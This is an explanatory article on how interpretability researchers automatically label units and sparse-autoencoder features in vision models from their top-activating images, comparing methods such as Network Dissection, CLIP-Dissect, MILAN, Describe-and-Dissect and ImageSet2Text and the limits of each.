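# Finding the visual concept shared by a set of images, and using it to label features in vision models

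## What a set of images can share, and why interpretability asks

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In a vision model, the input is an image, and the output may be a class name such as "rabbit" or a map of object outlines. The network has thousands of small parts between the two, each of which produces a number in response to the image. Training sets these parts automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, where engineers understand the role of every component.

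The usual way to find out what a part does is to collect the images that activate it most and ask what they have in common. At first people did this by eye. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a given part. They named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six kinds, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. For around 60% of the parts in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the theme. Today a captioning model or a vision-language model usually describes what the images share, and its text becomes the part's label.

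### Terms

A *unit* is any part of a network with one activation value per input, as in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). It can be a single neuron, a channel, or a direction in the network's activations. A channel is a filter that a convolutional network applies at every position in the image, and averaging its outputs over the positions gives one value. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons.

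Directions matter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One widely held explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the original activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the few that are not (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Each entry in the longer list is an *SAE feature*. Researchers still dispute whether these features are easier to interpret than neurons, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another.

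There are also so many features that labelling them has to be automated. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images.

The *probing dataset* is the collection of images researchers run through the network to see which ones activate a unit. The *exemplar set* is the images, or image regions, that activate the unit most strongly. *MILAN*, the labelling method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), uses an exemplar set of 15 images for each unit. If a unit has a value at each position in the image, an *activation mask* marks the region where the unit is active.

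Two kinds of model do most of the describing. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. For example, the prompt in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a unit's top images in a 3×3 grid and has the VLM complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". A *CLIP-type model* maps images and texts into one vector space, where closeness measures how well they match, so it can rank supplied descriptions but can't write its own. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original CLIP, which learned to match images and texts by predicting which caption goes with which image, on 400 million pairs from the internet.

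### Ten dogs on snow

Suppose a unit's exemplar set consists of ten photographs, each showing a dog on snow. The descriptions "animal", "dog", "snow", "dog on snow" and "outdoor photograph" are all true of every photograph. Counting how many exemplars each description fits therefore can't distinguish between them, and adding ten more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help.

The descriptions come apart only on photographs outside the set. If each of them were the whole truth about the unit, this is where the unit would be active:

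| Label | Dog on a sofa | Fox in a forest | Empty ski slope | City street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | yes | yes | no | no |
| dog | yes | no | no | no |
| snow | no | no | yes | no |
| dog on snow | no | no | no | no |
| outdoor photograph | no | yes | yes | yes |

No two rows are the same, so four well-chosen photographs could decide between labels that the ten exemplars cannot separate.

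The exemplars provide some evidence. If the unit responded equally to every animal, and the probing dataset held thousands of cats and horses, all ten exemplars would be very unlikely to show dogs, so "animal" looks unlikely. But that inference depends on what else is in the dataset. If nearly every snow scene in it includes a dog, a unit for snow and a unit for dogs on snow could easily have the same ten exemplars. The list of five is also incomplete. The photographs may share a white background, or a dark shape against a pale background, and a unit could respond to either.

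### Two questions, one procedure

Researchers use the same procedure to answer two different questions, which makes the questions easy to confuse. The first is what the images have in common, and anyone can check an answer by looking at them. "Dog on snow" is a correct and fairly full answer. The second is what the unit in the network responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues set the standard that a good explanation should describe which inputs cause a high activation and which do not. If the unit in fact responds to snow, "dog on snow" is the wrong explanation of the unit, even though it describes the photographs correctly.

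This happens with real units. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but may be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons.

A label can also describe a unit's top images correctly and still predict its activation badly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it easily counts as a Monarch detector by the three-quarters standard that Zhou and colleagues used. But of the 1,241 Monarch photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, only those 59 activated the unit as strongly as the top 60 did, and 72 gave an activation of exactly zero. If the activation threshold is lowered enough to include most Monarchs,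 over 99% of the images that pass it show something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

Activation masks can help, since a mask over the snow points away from "dog", but they can also mislead. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that they call "Elsewhere" concepts. These features are active across an image except where a particular object is, and they become inactive if the object is removed. On the ten photographs, an "Elsewhere" feature for dogs would have a mask covering the snow. Anyone labeling the feature from its mask would write "snow", but the feature would be inactive on a photograph of an empty ski slope.

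Two SAE features can be active in nearly the same regions of nearly the same images and still represent different properties. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the presence of a visual pattern and its density. The paper also measures how well labels predict activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote labels from features' top images, then used each label to pick which of two new photographs activated the feature more. It was right between 59% and 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model, compared with 50% for guessing. Gu and colleagues made the task hard by choosing pairs of photographs that the vision model encodes similarly but that differ sharply in how much they activate the feature. The labels would presumably do better on random pairs, but hard pairs better test whether a label describes the feature itself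 and not just the general kind of image that activates it.

Neither question covers what the rest of the network does with the unit. Even entirely coherent top images don't show that a feature has any causal influence on the model's behaviour, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out for vision models.

### Network Dissection

The first method to label units automatically, according to Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, was Network Dissection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, began by merging several existing datasets into one called Broden, whose labels mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where each object, part, material or colour appears. They ran Broden through a network and, for each unit, found the activation level that only 0.5% of all image positions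 exceed. The positions above that level form the unit's activation mask. They then compared the mask with the marked region of each concept in turn:

IoU = Σ |mask ∩ concept| / Σ |mask ∪ concept|

This is *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Both counts are totals over the images in the dataset that have labels of the same category as the concept. If a mask covers 10,000 pixels, snow covers 15,000, and 5,000 belong to both, the union is 20,000 and the score is 0.25. The highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

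The threshold of 0.04 is low, since a mask and a concept of equal area can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many units qualify but not how networks rank. That is enough for comparing networks, but less reassuring for someone who wants to trust a particular label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even at this threshold, only a small fraction of units qualify in ResNet, the most interpretable architecture by this measure. A later version of the method, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), replaced the human pixel labels with a segmentation model that recognises 1,825 concepts. One of its showcase units, an airplane detector, scores 9.0%. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores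 for "bus" in three networks and found buses in fewer than three quarters of each unit's top 60 images.

In one respect, though, Network Dissection was better than some later methods. Its sums include images far outside the exemplar set, so every patch of snow that leaves the unit inactive lowers the score for "snow". The score therefore measures what the unit responds to. The human check that Bau and colleagues ran tested only what the images share, because raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret at all, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 71% in its fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by humans.

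Later researchers worked hardest to remove the limits of a fixed vocabulary. Bau and colleagues tested each unit against 1,197 concepts and acknowledged that a unit matching anything else would score badly, even if its meaning was clear to a person. Their method could label a unit "dog" or "snow", but not "dog on snow". It labelled one unit "chequered", a texture on its list, where human annotators had chosen "windows". Adding a concept meant marking its pixels in a new set of images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for pixel labels by using a CLIP-type model to score how well each image matches each concept. The method therefore works with any list of words, and Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common in English. MILAN, trained on human descriptions of some 20,000 units, generates free text and so needs no list. Bai and colleagues needed no such training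 data, because they used general-purpose models to caption a unit's top images and summarise the captions.

### The steps in order

Current methods differ in which steps they include and sometimes in their order. Bouanani and colleagues, for instance, introduce contrasting images while the VLM is still writing its candidates. The full procedure, applied to the dogs, is as follows.

1. **Select.** Run the probing dataset through the network and keep the images, or the masked regions, with the highest activations. These are the ten photographs.
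2. **Describe.** Have a captioning model or a VLM propose several candidate descriptions, such as the five in the table.
3. **Score.** Rate how well each candidate matches the unit's images, often with a CLIP-type model.
4. **Contrast.** Find images that resemble the exemplars but activate the unit only weakly. If dogs on grass leave it inactive, "dog" and "animal" are in trouble.
5. **Test.** Try the chosen label on images that had no part in choosing it, such as newly generated pictures of snow without dogs, or change the unit's activation inside the network and observe what follows.

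## Choosing and presenting the images

The label a unit gets depends partly on which images are chosen as its exemplars and on how the unit's active regions are shown in those images.

### From an activation map to an exemplar set

To rank whole images, researchers first reduce a unit's activation map (its activations at every position in an image) to one number, usually the mean or the maximum.

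Ranking images by a unit's mean activation can give the opposite order to ranking them by its maximum. Suppose the unit's activation map has 49 positions. In a photograph of a distant dog, the unit has an activation of 10 at one position and zero everywhere else, so its mean is about 0.2 and its maximum is 10. In a close-up of fur, it has an activation of 2 at every position, so its mean and maximum are both 2. The close-up ranks first by mean, and the distant dog ranks first by maximum. Ranking by the mean favours whatever fills the frame, such as textures, backgrounds and large objects, while ranking by the maximum favours small things that activate the unit strongly.

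*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean, as does Describe-and-Dissect, the labelling method of Bai and colleagues. The choice can also bias a comparison between methods. When Bai and colleagues had crowd workers rate labels from several methods, they showed the workers the ten images with the highest mean activation. They acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better, and that no choice of images is good for every method.

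The simplest rule after ranking is to keep a fixed number of images. MILAN keeps 15, and Ferrando and colleagues keep five. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports taking the top 25 for each feature, although its example figure and its prompt both use nine. The alternative is to keep everything above a percentile, as Network Dissection does with the top 0.5% of positions.

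When the number of exemplars is fixed, a larger probing dataset makes the selection more extreme. Exemplars often come from the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the top 25 are 0.002% of them. A label based on so few images may not fit the many more that activate the unit moderately, as happened with the Monarch unit in AlexNet. Both rules also select images relative to the unit's own activations, so even a unit that barely responds to anything has top-ranked images and gets a label.

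### How much the ranking helps

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels written from top-ranked images are better than labels written from random ones. They studied neurons in LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, using 23,000 image-text pairs. For each neuron, GPT-4o wrote one label from the samples ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and another from five random samples.

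To score a label for a visual neuron (one that responds to parts of the image but hardly to text), Xu and colleagues gave it to a segmentation model, which marked the matching region in the images ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. The score is the correlation between the marked region and the neuron's real activations across the image. These are the averages for 800 neurons of each kind:

| Kind of neuron | Top-ranked samples | Random samples |
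|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

The advantage for visual neurons is surprisingly small, and it was about as small in a second model, InternVL 2.5 (0.148 against 0.132). This is probably due in part to the test. All the scoring images come from the neuron's top 20, so the score measures whether a label points to the right part of an image that strongly activates the neuron, but not whether it distinguishes those images from the rest of the dataset. One would expect top-ranked exemplars to help most with that distinction. A vague label such as "people" can score reasonably well if people are usually in the active region.

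Even a perfect label would score below 1, because the segmentation model marks each patch as either in or out, while real activations vary in strength. Still, a score of 0.160 is weak evidence that the labels locate what activates these neurons.

### Showing where the unit is active

The simplest presentation is a grid of whole, unmarked images. The out-of-distribution study adds a number from 0 to 10 for how strongly each photograph activates the feature. The numbers help to compare photographs, but they don't show which part of a photograph matters. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it's unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

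Marking where a neuron activates in an image can change how a model describes the neuron. Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o five unmarked photographs of rooms, and it described a neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms". They then shaded the same photographs so that the patches that activated the neuron more were clearer. GPT-4o's new description was "things related to lamps", which fits the activations better. Xu and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

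Ferrando and colleagues compared masked images and heatmaps as ways of showing a VLM where a feature is active. A masked image hides every patch where the feature is inactive. A heatmap overlays green on the active patches and leaves the rest of the image visible. In both cases, they prompted the VLM to describe the highlighted element and ignore the visual effect.

One of their features is ambiguous in almost exactly the way Nguyen and colleagues describe. From the top images, the VLM generated the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". A different method, which adds the feature to the model's activations while the model processes a blank image, produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

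Ferrando and colleagues checked how common this was among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active region. They counted the cases where the blank-image method described a background and the label from the top images described an animal. For Gemma 3, a VLM from Google, they found 23 with masks and 125 with heatmaps. (The paper gives the heatmap figure as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%.) For InternVL3, they found 19 with masks and 125 with heatmaps. Because they picked these features for disagreement, the counts are weak evidence of how often this happens across all features. The large gap between masks and heatmaps makes sense, though, because a heatmap leaves the animal visible and the VLM can describe it despite the instruction.

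That would seem to settle the matter in favour of masks, but the scores over all features are mixed:

| Score for labels from the top five images | Gemma 3, masks | Gemma 3, heatmaps | InternVL3, masks | InternVL3, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the active region (IoU) | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| CLIP match with the active region | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| Generated images against random photographs | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.775 |

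The last row gives the probability that an image generated from the label activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. Masks do better on the first two scores, and heatmaps do better on the third.

Each score probably favours one format. The CLIP comparison uses masked photographs, which suits labels written from them. The generated images are whole scenes, so a wrong label can score well by accident. If a feature responds to branches but is labelled "bird", a generated picture of a bird perched on a branch will still activate it. The heatmap labels' higher third score therefore doesn't show that they are more accurate.

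Masks that hide the rest of the scene also hide what the active region belongs to, so a patch of brown fur may not be recognisable as part of a dog.

**Crops.** Describe-and-Dissect begins by cutting out the active regions. For each of a unit's top images, Otsu's method finds the cut-off that best separates active from inactive positions. It picks the cut-off that maximises

W₁ W₂ (μ₁ − μ₂)²

where W₁ and W₂ are the shares of positions below and above the cut-off, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean activations of the two groups. The method then draws boxes around the areas above the cut-off and crops the largest ones, skipping any box that overlaps too much with an earlier one. (Bai and colleagues give the overlap limit as an IoU of 4, but IoU can't exceed 1, so this is presumably a misprint.)

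The crops then join the probing dataset, and the network processes them like any other image. A crop is more informative than a mask drawn on the original photograph because it reaches the exemplar set only if it activates the unit strongly without the rest of the scene. Cropping also offsets the mean's bias against small objects, since the distant dog fills much more of a crop than of the original photograph.

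Describe-and-Dissect keeps the whole images as well as the crops, because Bai and colleagues found that crops alone can give vague or spurious descriptions. For one unit in an early layer, the crops showed only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". For another, the crops were so small that the captioning model tended to produce spurious captions, and the whole images made it clearer that the theme was dogs.

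Bai and colleagues count both cases as improvements. The second is convincing, but the first is less so. Early layers mostly detect simple properties such as colour, and a unit that responded to blue would also have many sea photographs among its top images, so "aquatic" could be the wrong label for the unit even if it describes the photographs correctly.

**Attention overlays.** In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing location with heatmaps helps GPT-4o-mini describe SAE features in the language part of several VLMs. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to five top samples, with or without heatmaps, and then judged whether new samples matched the description. In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised its F1 score by about 0.2. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most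 of the samples that activate the feature and wrongly accepts few others.

That is a large gain, but there are two reasons not to credit all of it to better descriptions. First, the heatmaps come from the attention heads (components that move information between positions) that contribute most to the feature. They show where those heads attended, not where the feature itself was active. Second, GPT-4o-mini also got heatmaps when it judged the new samples, so some of the gain may come from an easier judging task. Giving it heatmaps only while it wrote the descriptions would separate the two effects.

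### Limits set by the probing dataset

Ranking can only find images that are in the probing dataset. Nguyen and colleagues note that the space of possible images is so vast that the dataset may lack many images that would reveal what a unit responds to. If the dataset had no foxes, a unit that responded equally to dogs and foxes would look like a dog unit, however the exemplars were presented.

Bai and colleagues found something similar with a model trained on aerial photographs of farmland. They sorted the labels in one of its layers into six types of land cover, and none fell under water and wetlands, which made up only about 0.275% of the dataset. They suspect this imbalance is part of the reason. Shrubland was also missing, which they attribute to its similarity to cultivated land.

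A probing dataset can also introduce concepts that have little to do with the model's task. To label the units of a satellite image classifier, Bai and colleagues combined satellite images with ImageNet and Broden, which contain everyday photographs. "Fishing" was the most common label in the fourth layer, given to 41.65% of its units. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy for any of the ten land-cover classes, so Bai and colleagues conclude that they are irrelevant to the classification. The label may well come from the everyday photographs, a kind of image the classifier never saw in training. These photographs would make up most of the units' top images if the units hardly respond to satellite images.

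Ferrando and colleagues found that labels improved as they added images to the dataset, but that the gains shrank beyond about 15,000 images. This result is an average over many features, so a feature for something rare could still need far more. Adding images of the wrong kind can also make labels worse, as the satellite example suggests.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose the ten photographs of dogs on snow were all frames from one video. They would share the dog, its collar, the light and the fence behind it, and together would provide little more evidence than one photograph. A VLM given all ten could well produce "brown dog with a red collar by a fence", which fits every image but is far too specific. Batra and colleagues remove repeated samples when they combine datasets, but they don't report how much difference this makes. In Describe-and-Dissect, a photograph and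 a crop from it can both reach the exemplar set, because the overlap limit only compares crops with one another.

Even with varied images, the top few may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this can happen with the common practice of looking at the top nine, and cite a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Xu and colleagues found a visual neuron that responds to people in some of its top 50 images and to a bracket in others.

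Showing too few exemplars can hide a unit's second concept. If a unit responds to both people and brackets, 80% of the images that strongly activate it show people, and their order is random, five exemplars will all show people about one time in three. With 25 exemplars, this happens less than 1% of the time. But the order often isn't random, and if people always activate the unit a little more than brackets do, the top 25 may contain no brackets. Spacing the exemplars out, as Xu and colleagues do, helps only if the second concept appears by rank 17.

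## Captioning each image and summarising the captions

An ordinary captioning model describes one image at a time, so it can't directly identify what ten images share. One workaround is to caption each image separately and then look for what the captions have in common. Comparing text is much easier to automate than comparing images, but this step uses only the captions, so it misses anything they leave out.

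### Picking one caption for a whole set

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tried this on clusters of images, not on the top images of a unit. The clusters came from SeLa and MoCo, two methods that learn from unlabelled images, and there were 3,000 for each method. Laina and colleagues captioned the images with an off-the-shelf model and then chose one existing caption to stand for each cluster. Their rule gives every caption *s* in the cluster a score:

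score(s) = (average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to the captions of all other clusters)

Each caption's score is its average distance from the other captions in its cluster minus its average distance from the captions of other clusters, and the caption with the lowest score is chosen. The subtraction penalises captions that would fit almost any cluster. The distance between two captions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. Suppose that, in a cluster of dogs on snow, "a dog" has an average distance of 0.25 from the other captions in the cluster and 0.60 from the captions of other clusters. Its score is −0.35. If "a dog in the snow" has average distances of 0.30 and 0.80, its score is −0.50, so it is chosen over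 "a dog".

To test the descriptions, Laina and colleagues gave people a description and two images, and asked which image belonged to the cluster. With automatic descriptions, people were right between 79% and 99% of the time, depending on how mixed the cluster was. With descriptions written by humans, they did at most six percentage points better, and sometimes did worse.

Those scores are high, but the wrong image was random, and "dog" is usually enough to tell a dog cluster from a random photograph. In a harder test, Laina and colleagues used each description as a web search, took ten of the resulting images, and checked where SeLa would place them. SeLa assigned them to the right cluster out of 3,000 only 7.9% of the time, partly because many clusters are near-duplicates. For the clusters used in the human tests, human descriptions still did better than automatic ones, leading to the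 right cluster 18.4% of the time compared with 12.6%. The subtraction in the rule helped only a little, raising the overall score from 7.6% to 7.9%.

Many of the descriptions were too general. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions. Twenty-one clusters were captioned "dogs playing in the grass", and another eighteen "a dog in a dog". Laina and colleagues found that the dog clusters tended to differ in fur, colour, activity, pose or viewpoint, which the captions mostly didn't mention. Other descriptions named the wrong kind of thing. A cluster that a person might call "felt material" was captioned "tennis ball", and one that looked like "black circle" was captioned "cup of coffee".

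Laina and colleagues blame captioning models' training data, which rarely describes textures or patterns. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* makes the same criticism of their results and adds that standard caption datasets cover only scene-level details of single images. The MILAN team therefore paid people to write 60,000 new descriptions of image regions instead of using an existing captioner.

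### From captions to candidate labels

Describe-and-Dissect keeps the off-the-shelf captioner but replaces the picking rule with a language model, which can write a phrase that appears in none of the captions. After the cropping step, Bai and colleagues caption each of a unit's top images with BLIP. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first simplifies each caption and deletes unnecessary details. It then takes all the simplified captions together and writes a label of one to five words for what most of them, "not necessarily all", have in common. This produces five candidate labels, and a later step chooses between them with synthetic images.

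The prompt for the second pass contains two worked examples. In one, the captions describe a tractor, an ottoman, a dress, a car and a spool, all red, and the label is "red-themed scenes". In the other, the label is "multicolored textiles", although only one of the five captions mentions a fabric and one describes a windmill. The examples encourage the model to ignore odd captions and to guess a little beyond the text. This makes the method robust to a bad caption, but presumably also more likely to produce a label that the images don't support.

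The captions need some kind of summary. When Bai and colleagues removed the language model and used the raw captions as candidate labels, one unit got the label "pile of oranges", which described only one image in a set whose shared theme was the colour orange.

Now take the ten photographs of dogs on snow. BLIP might plausibly caption them like this:

1. a brown dog running through the snow
2. a dog standing in the snow
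3. two dogs playing in the snow
4. a husky pulling a sled
5. a black dog with a ball in its mouth
6. a dog sitting on a snowy hill
7. a white dog lying in the snow
8. a dog in a red jacket standing in the snow
9. a man walking his dog in the snow
10. a dog looking at the camera

All ten captions mention a dog, and seven mention snow. The five candidates could well be "dogs in snow", "winter dog activities", "dogs playing outdoors", "pets in winter" and "dogs". If the unit responds to snow, every candidate is wrong because each includes the dog, so choosing carefully between them doesn't help.

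### What the captions leave out

The unit might instead respond to a dark shape against a pale background. All ten photographs could have this property without any caption mentioning it, and the language model couldn't recover it because it gets no images. Bai and colleagues expect the method to miss purely visual properties, such as contrast, that units in lower layers sometimes respond to. Their failure cases include a unit that probably responds to patterns of lines. The lines in its top images are parts of other things, such as plants, and the method didn't pick them out. Another unit probably responds to animal ears, but its label leaves out the ears and wrongly describes the animals as resting.

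Details can also disappear after captioning, because the language model simplifies each caption separately before comparing any of them. Whether a detail is unnecessary depends on the other captions. "Seen from below" looks unnecessary in any single caption, but if all ten captions ended with it, the viewpoint would be the most interesting thing about the set.

The third loss comes from counting what the captions mention instead of what the images contain. Suppose the carton unit that may be labelled "cat" has ten top images, and cats sit in eight of the ten cartons. If the captioner names every cat but only half of the cartons, eight captions mention a cat and five mention a carton. A summary of "most" captions will be about cats, although the carton is the only object that appears in all ten images. Captioners learn from captions that people wrote for other purposes, and people tend to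 write about the animal and not the box. Cropping helps if it removes the cat, but the cat will often be inside the crop too.

A newer captioner doesn't necessarily solve this. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, the final labels were similar on average, but for some early-layer units BLIP-2 missed simple visual properties that BLIP had captured.

### The human study

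Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with three older methods in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took 800 random units from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 200 from ResNet-18, a smaller network trained to recognise scenes. Three workers evaluated each unit, and each worker saw its ten top images and four labels, one from each method. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label accurately described most of the ten images, and then picked the best label.

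| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, ResNet-50 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | 12.71% | 13.29% | 23.11% | 50.89% |
| Mean rating, ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-18 | 12.62% | 13.32% | 19.39% | 54.67% |

The results include only the responses in which the worker chose as best one of the labels they had rated highest. About a quarter of the responses failed this check, leaving 1,744 for ResNet-50 and 443 for ResNet-18. This failure rate suggests that some workers weren't paying much attention, but random clicking would make the methods look more alike. The advantage of Describe-and-Dissect is large and nearly the same in both networks.

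This advantage is limited to describing ten images, though. The workers saw only the top ten, so like the raters who checked Network Dissection's labels, they judged only what those images share. For a unit that responds to snow, "dogs in snow" could easily have beaten "snow". The workers' question was also almost the same as the prompt's instruction. The language model had to write a label that represents most of the captions, and the workers had to judge whether the label describes most of the images. The study is good evidence that the summarising step follows the prompt, but not of how the four methods would rank over all of a unit's activations. Bai and colleagues advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt", partly because they focus on top images.

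### Captions or single words?

Describe-and-Dissect differs from CLIP-Dissect in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much the free-text captions contribute. Bai and colleagues tested this separately by replacing BLIP with a CLIP-type model that gave each image the best-matching word from CLIP-Dissect's word list. The language model then summarised these words instead of captions, and everything else stayed the same.

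They measured the effect on the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50. Each of these stands for one ImageNet class, so the class name serves as the correct label. The scores below give the similarity between the generated labels and the class names, according to three language models:

| Similarity measure | BLIP captions | Single words | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.7598 | 0.7583 | 0.7080 |
| mpnet | 0.4588 | 0.4465 | 0.2788 |
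| BERTScore | 0.8286 | 0.8262 | 0.8206 |

Captions hardly beat single words. This isn't very surprising, since the correct answers are names of objects, and a list of 20,000 words covers many of those. Captions should matter more in the middle of the network, where a unit might respond to something like "striped fabric". Bai and colleagues report that single words were too limiting there, but they support this with selected examples, not a measurement. So the case for free-text captions is plausible, but they measured the benefit only where it was likely to be smallest.

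The scores are also hard to interpret because their scales are compressed. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues compared labels for hidden units with descriptions written by people. Labelling every unit "depictions" scored 0.786 on the CLIP measure, higher than any of the real methods. A score of 0.76 is therefore not obviously good, and only the differences between methods mean much.

The choice of language model seems to matter more, although the evidence is odd. On 26 output units, the CLIP score was 0.638 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.761 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.741 with LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta. Bai and colleagues conclude that better language models give better labels. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.760 on all 1,000 units, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo on the 26. Either the small sample was unusually hard for GPT-3.5 Turbo in particular, or something else went wrong in that run.

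### Asking questions instead of captioning

A captioner that leaves out the snow in three of ten photographs would probably mention it if asked what was on the ground. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around such questions. The system describes whole sets of images, often thousands at a time, and was not designed to label units. For the dogs on snow, it would work roughly as follows.

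1. **Start a graph.** The graph begins with the node "image" and three open branches: content, background and style.
2. **Ask.** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a question for one branch, such as "What is in the background of this image?" The system puts the question to ten random images from the set, one at a time.
3. **Guess.** GPT-4o-mini condenses the ten answers into one statement, such as "background: snow", and proposes further branches, such as the depth of the snow.
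4. **Generalise.** The sample may be unrepresentative, so the system also forms broader versions of the statement. It finds them in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. From "dog", one step up leads to "canine".
5. **Check.** A CLIP-type model compares every image in the set with phrases that support the statement and phrases that contradict it. For "dog", the supporting phrases include breeds, and the contradicting ones include other canines such as "wolf" and "fox". An image supports the statement if the phrase closest to it is a supporting one.
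6. **Keep.** The system adds the most specific version that at least 80% of the images support, and then moves on to the next branch.

It stops when no branches are left, or when five rounds in a row have added nothing. GPT-4o-mini then turns the graph into a paragraph.

This procedure fixes some of the problems with captions. Every image in the sample gets the same question, so an answer about snow doesn't depend on whether a captioner mentioned it. The check also counts what is in the images rather than what is in the captions. Still, a property can enter the description only if a question leads to it. Questions about style may or may not uncover "dark subject on a pale background".

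Riccio and colleagues had to build their own test sets. They made 116 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, by grouping images that had exactly the same caption. They made another 105 by grouping paintings from the WikiArt collection by genre, style and sometimes artist. A typical correct caption for a WikiArt set is "Landscapes in Romanticism Style". Each set contains between 50 and 4,112 images. For scoring, a language model shortened each description to one sentence, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether that sentence was equivalent to the correct caption.

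One of the comparison methods was to caption every image and have GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, summarise the captions. That is close to what Describe-and-Dissect does. The table shows the share of sets for which the judge accepted the answer:

| Method | Web images | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V on one random image | 0.302 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4V on a 3×3 grid | 0.284 | 0.208 |
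| GPT-4V captions, then a summary | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| ImageSet2Text | 0.345 | 0.248 |

Captioning and summarising did badly on both collections. On the web images, it did worse than looking at a single random image, even though it used the whole set. The single image had an advantage there because all the images in a set share one caption, and any of them might be enough to guess it. For the paintings, style shows up mainly in what many of them share. A caption of one painting is more likely to mention a river than Romanticism, so nine separate captions may never mention the common style that a grid of the nine paintings makes visible.

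The low scores probably exaggerate the weakness of summaries, though. Riccio and colleagues removed repeated captions before summarising, which lost the information about how common each one was. The judge also compares wording with just one reference caption. A different score uses a CLIP-type model to measure how well the text matches the web images themselves. On that score, the summary and the grid both got 0.314, and ImageSet2Text got 0.325. So the summaries probably fitted the images reasonably well but differed from the reference, perhaps by being more general.

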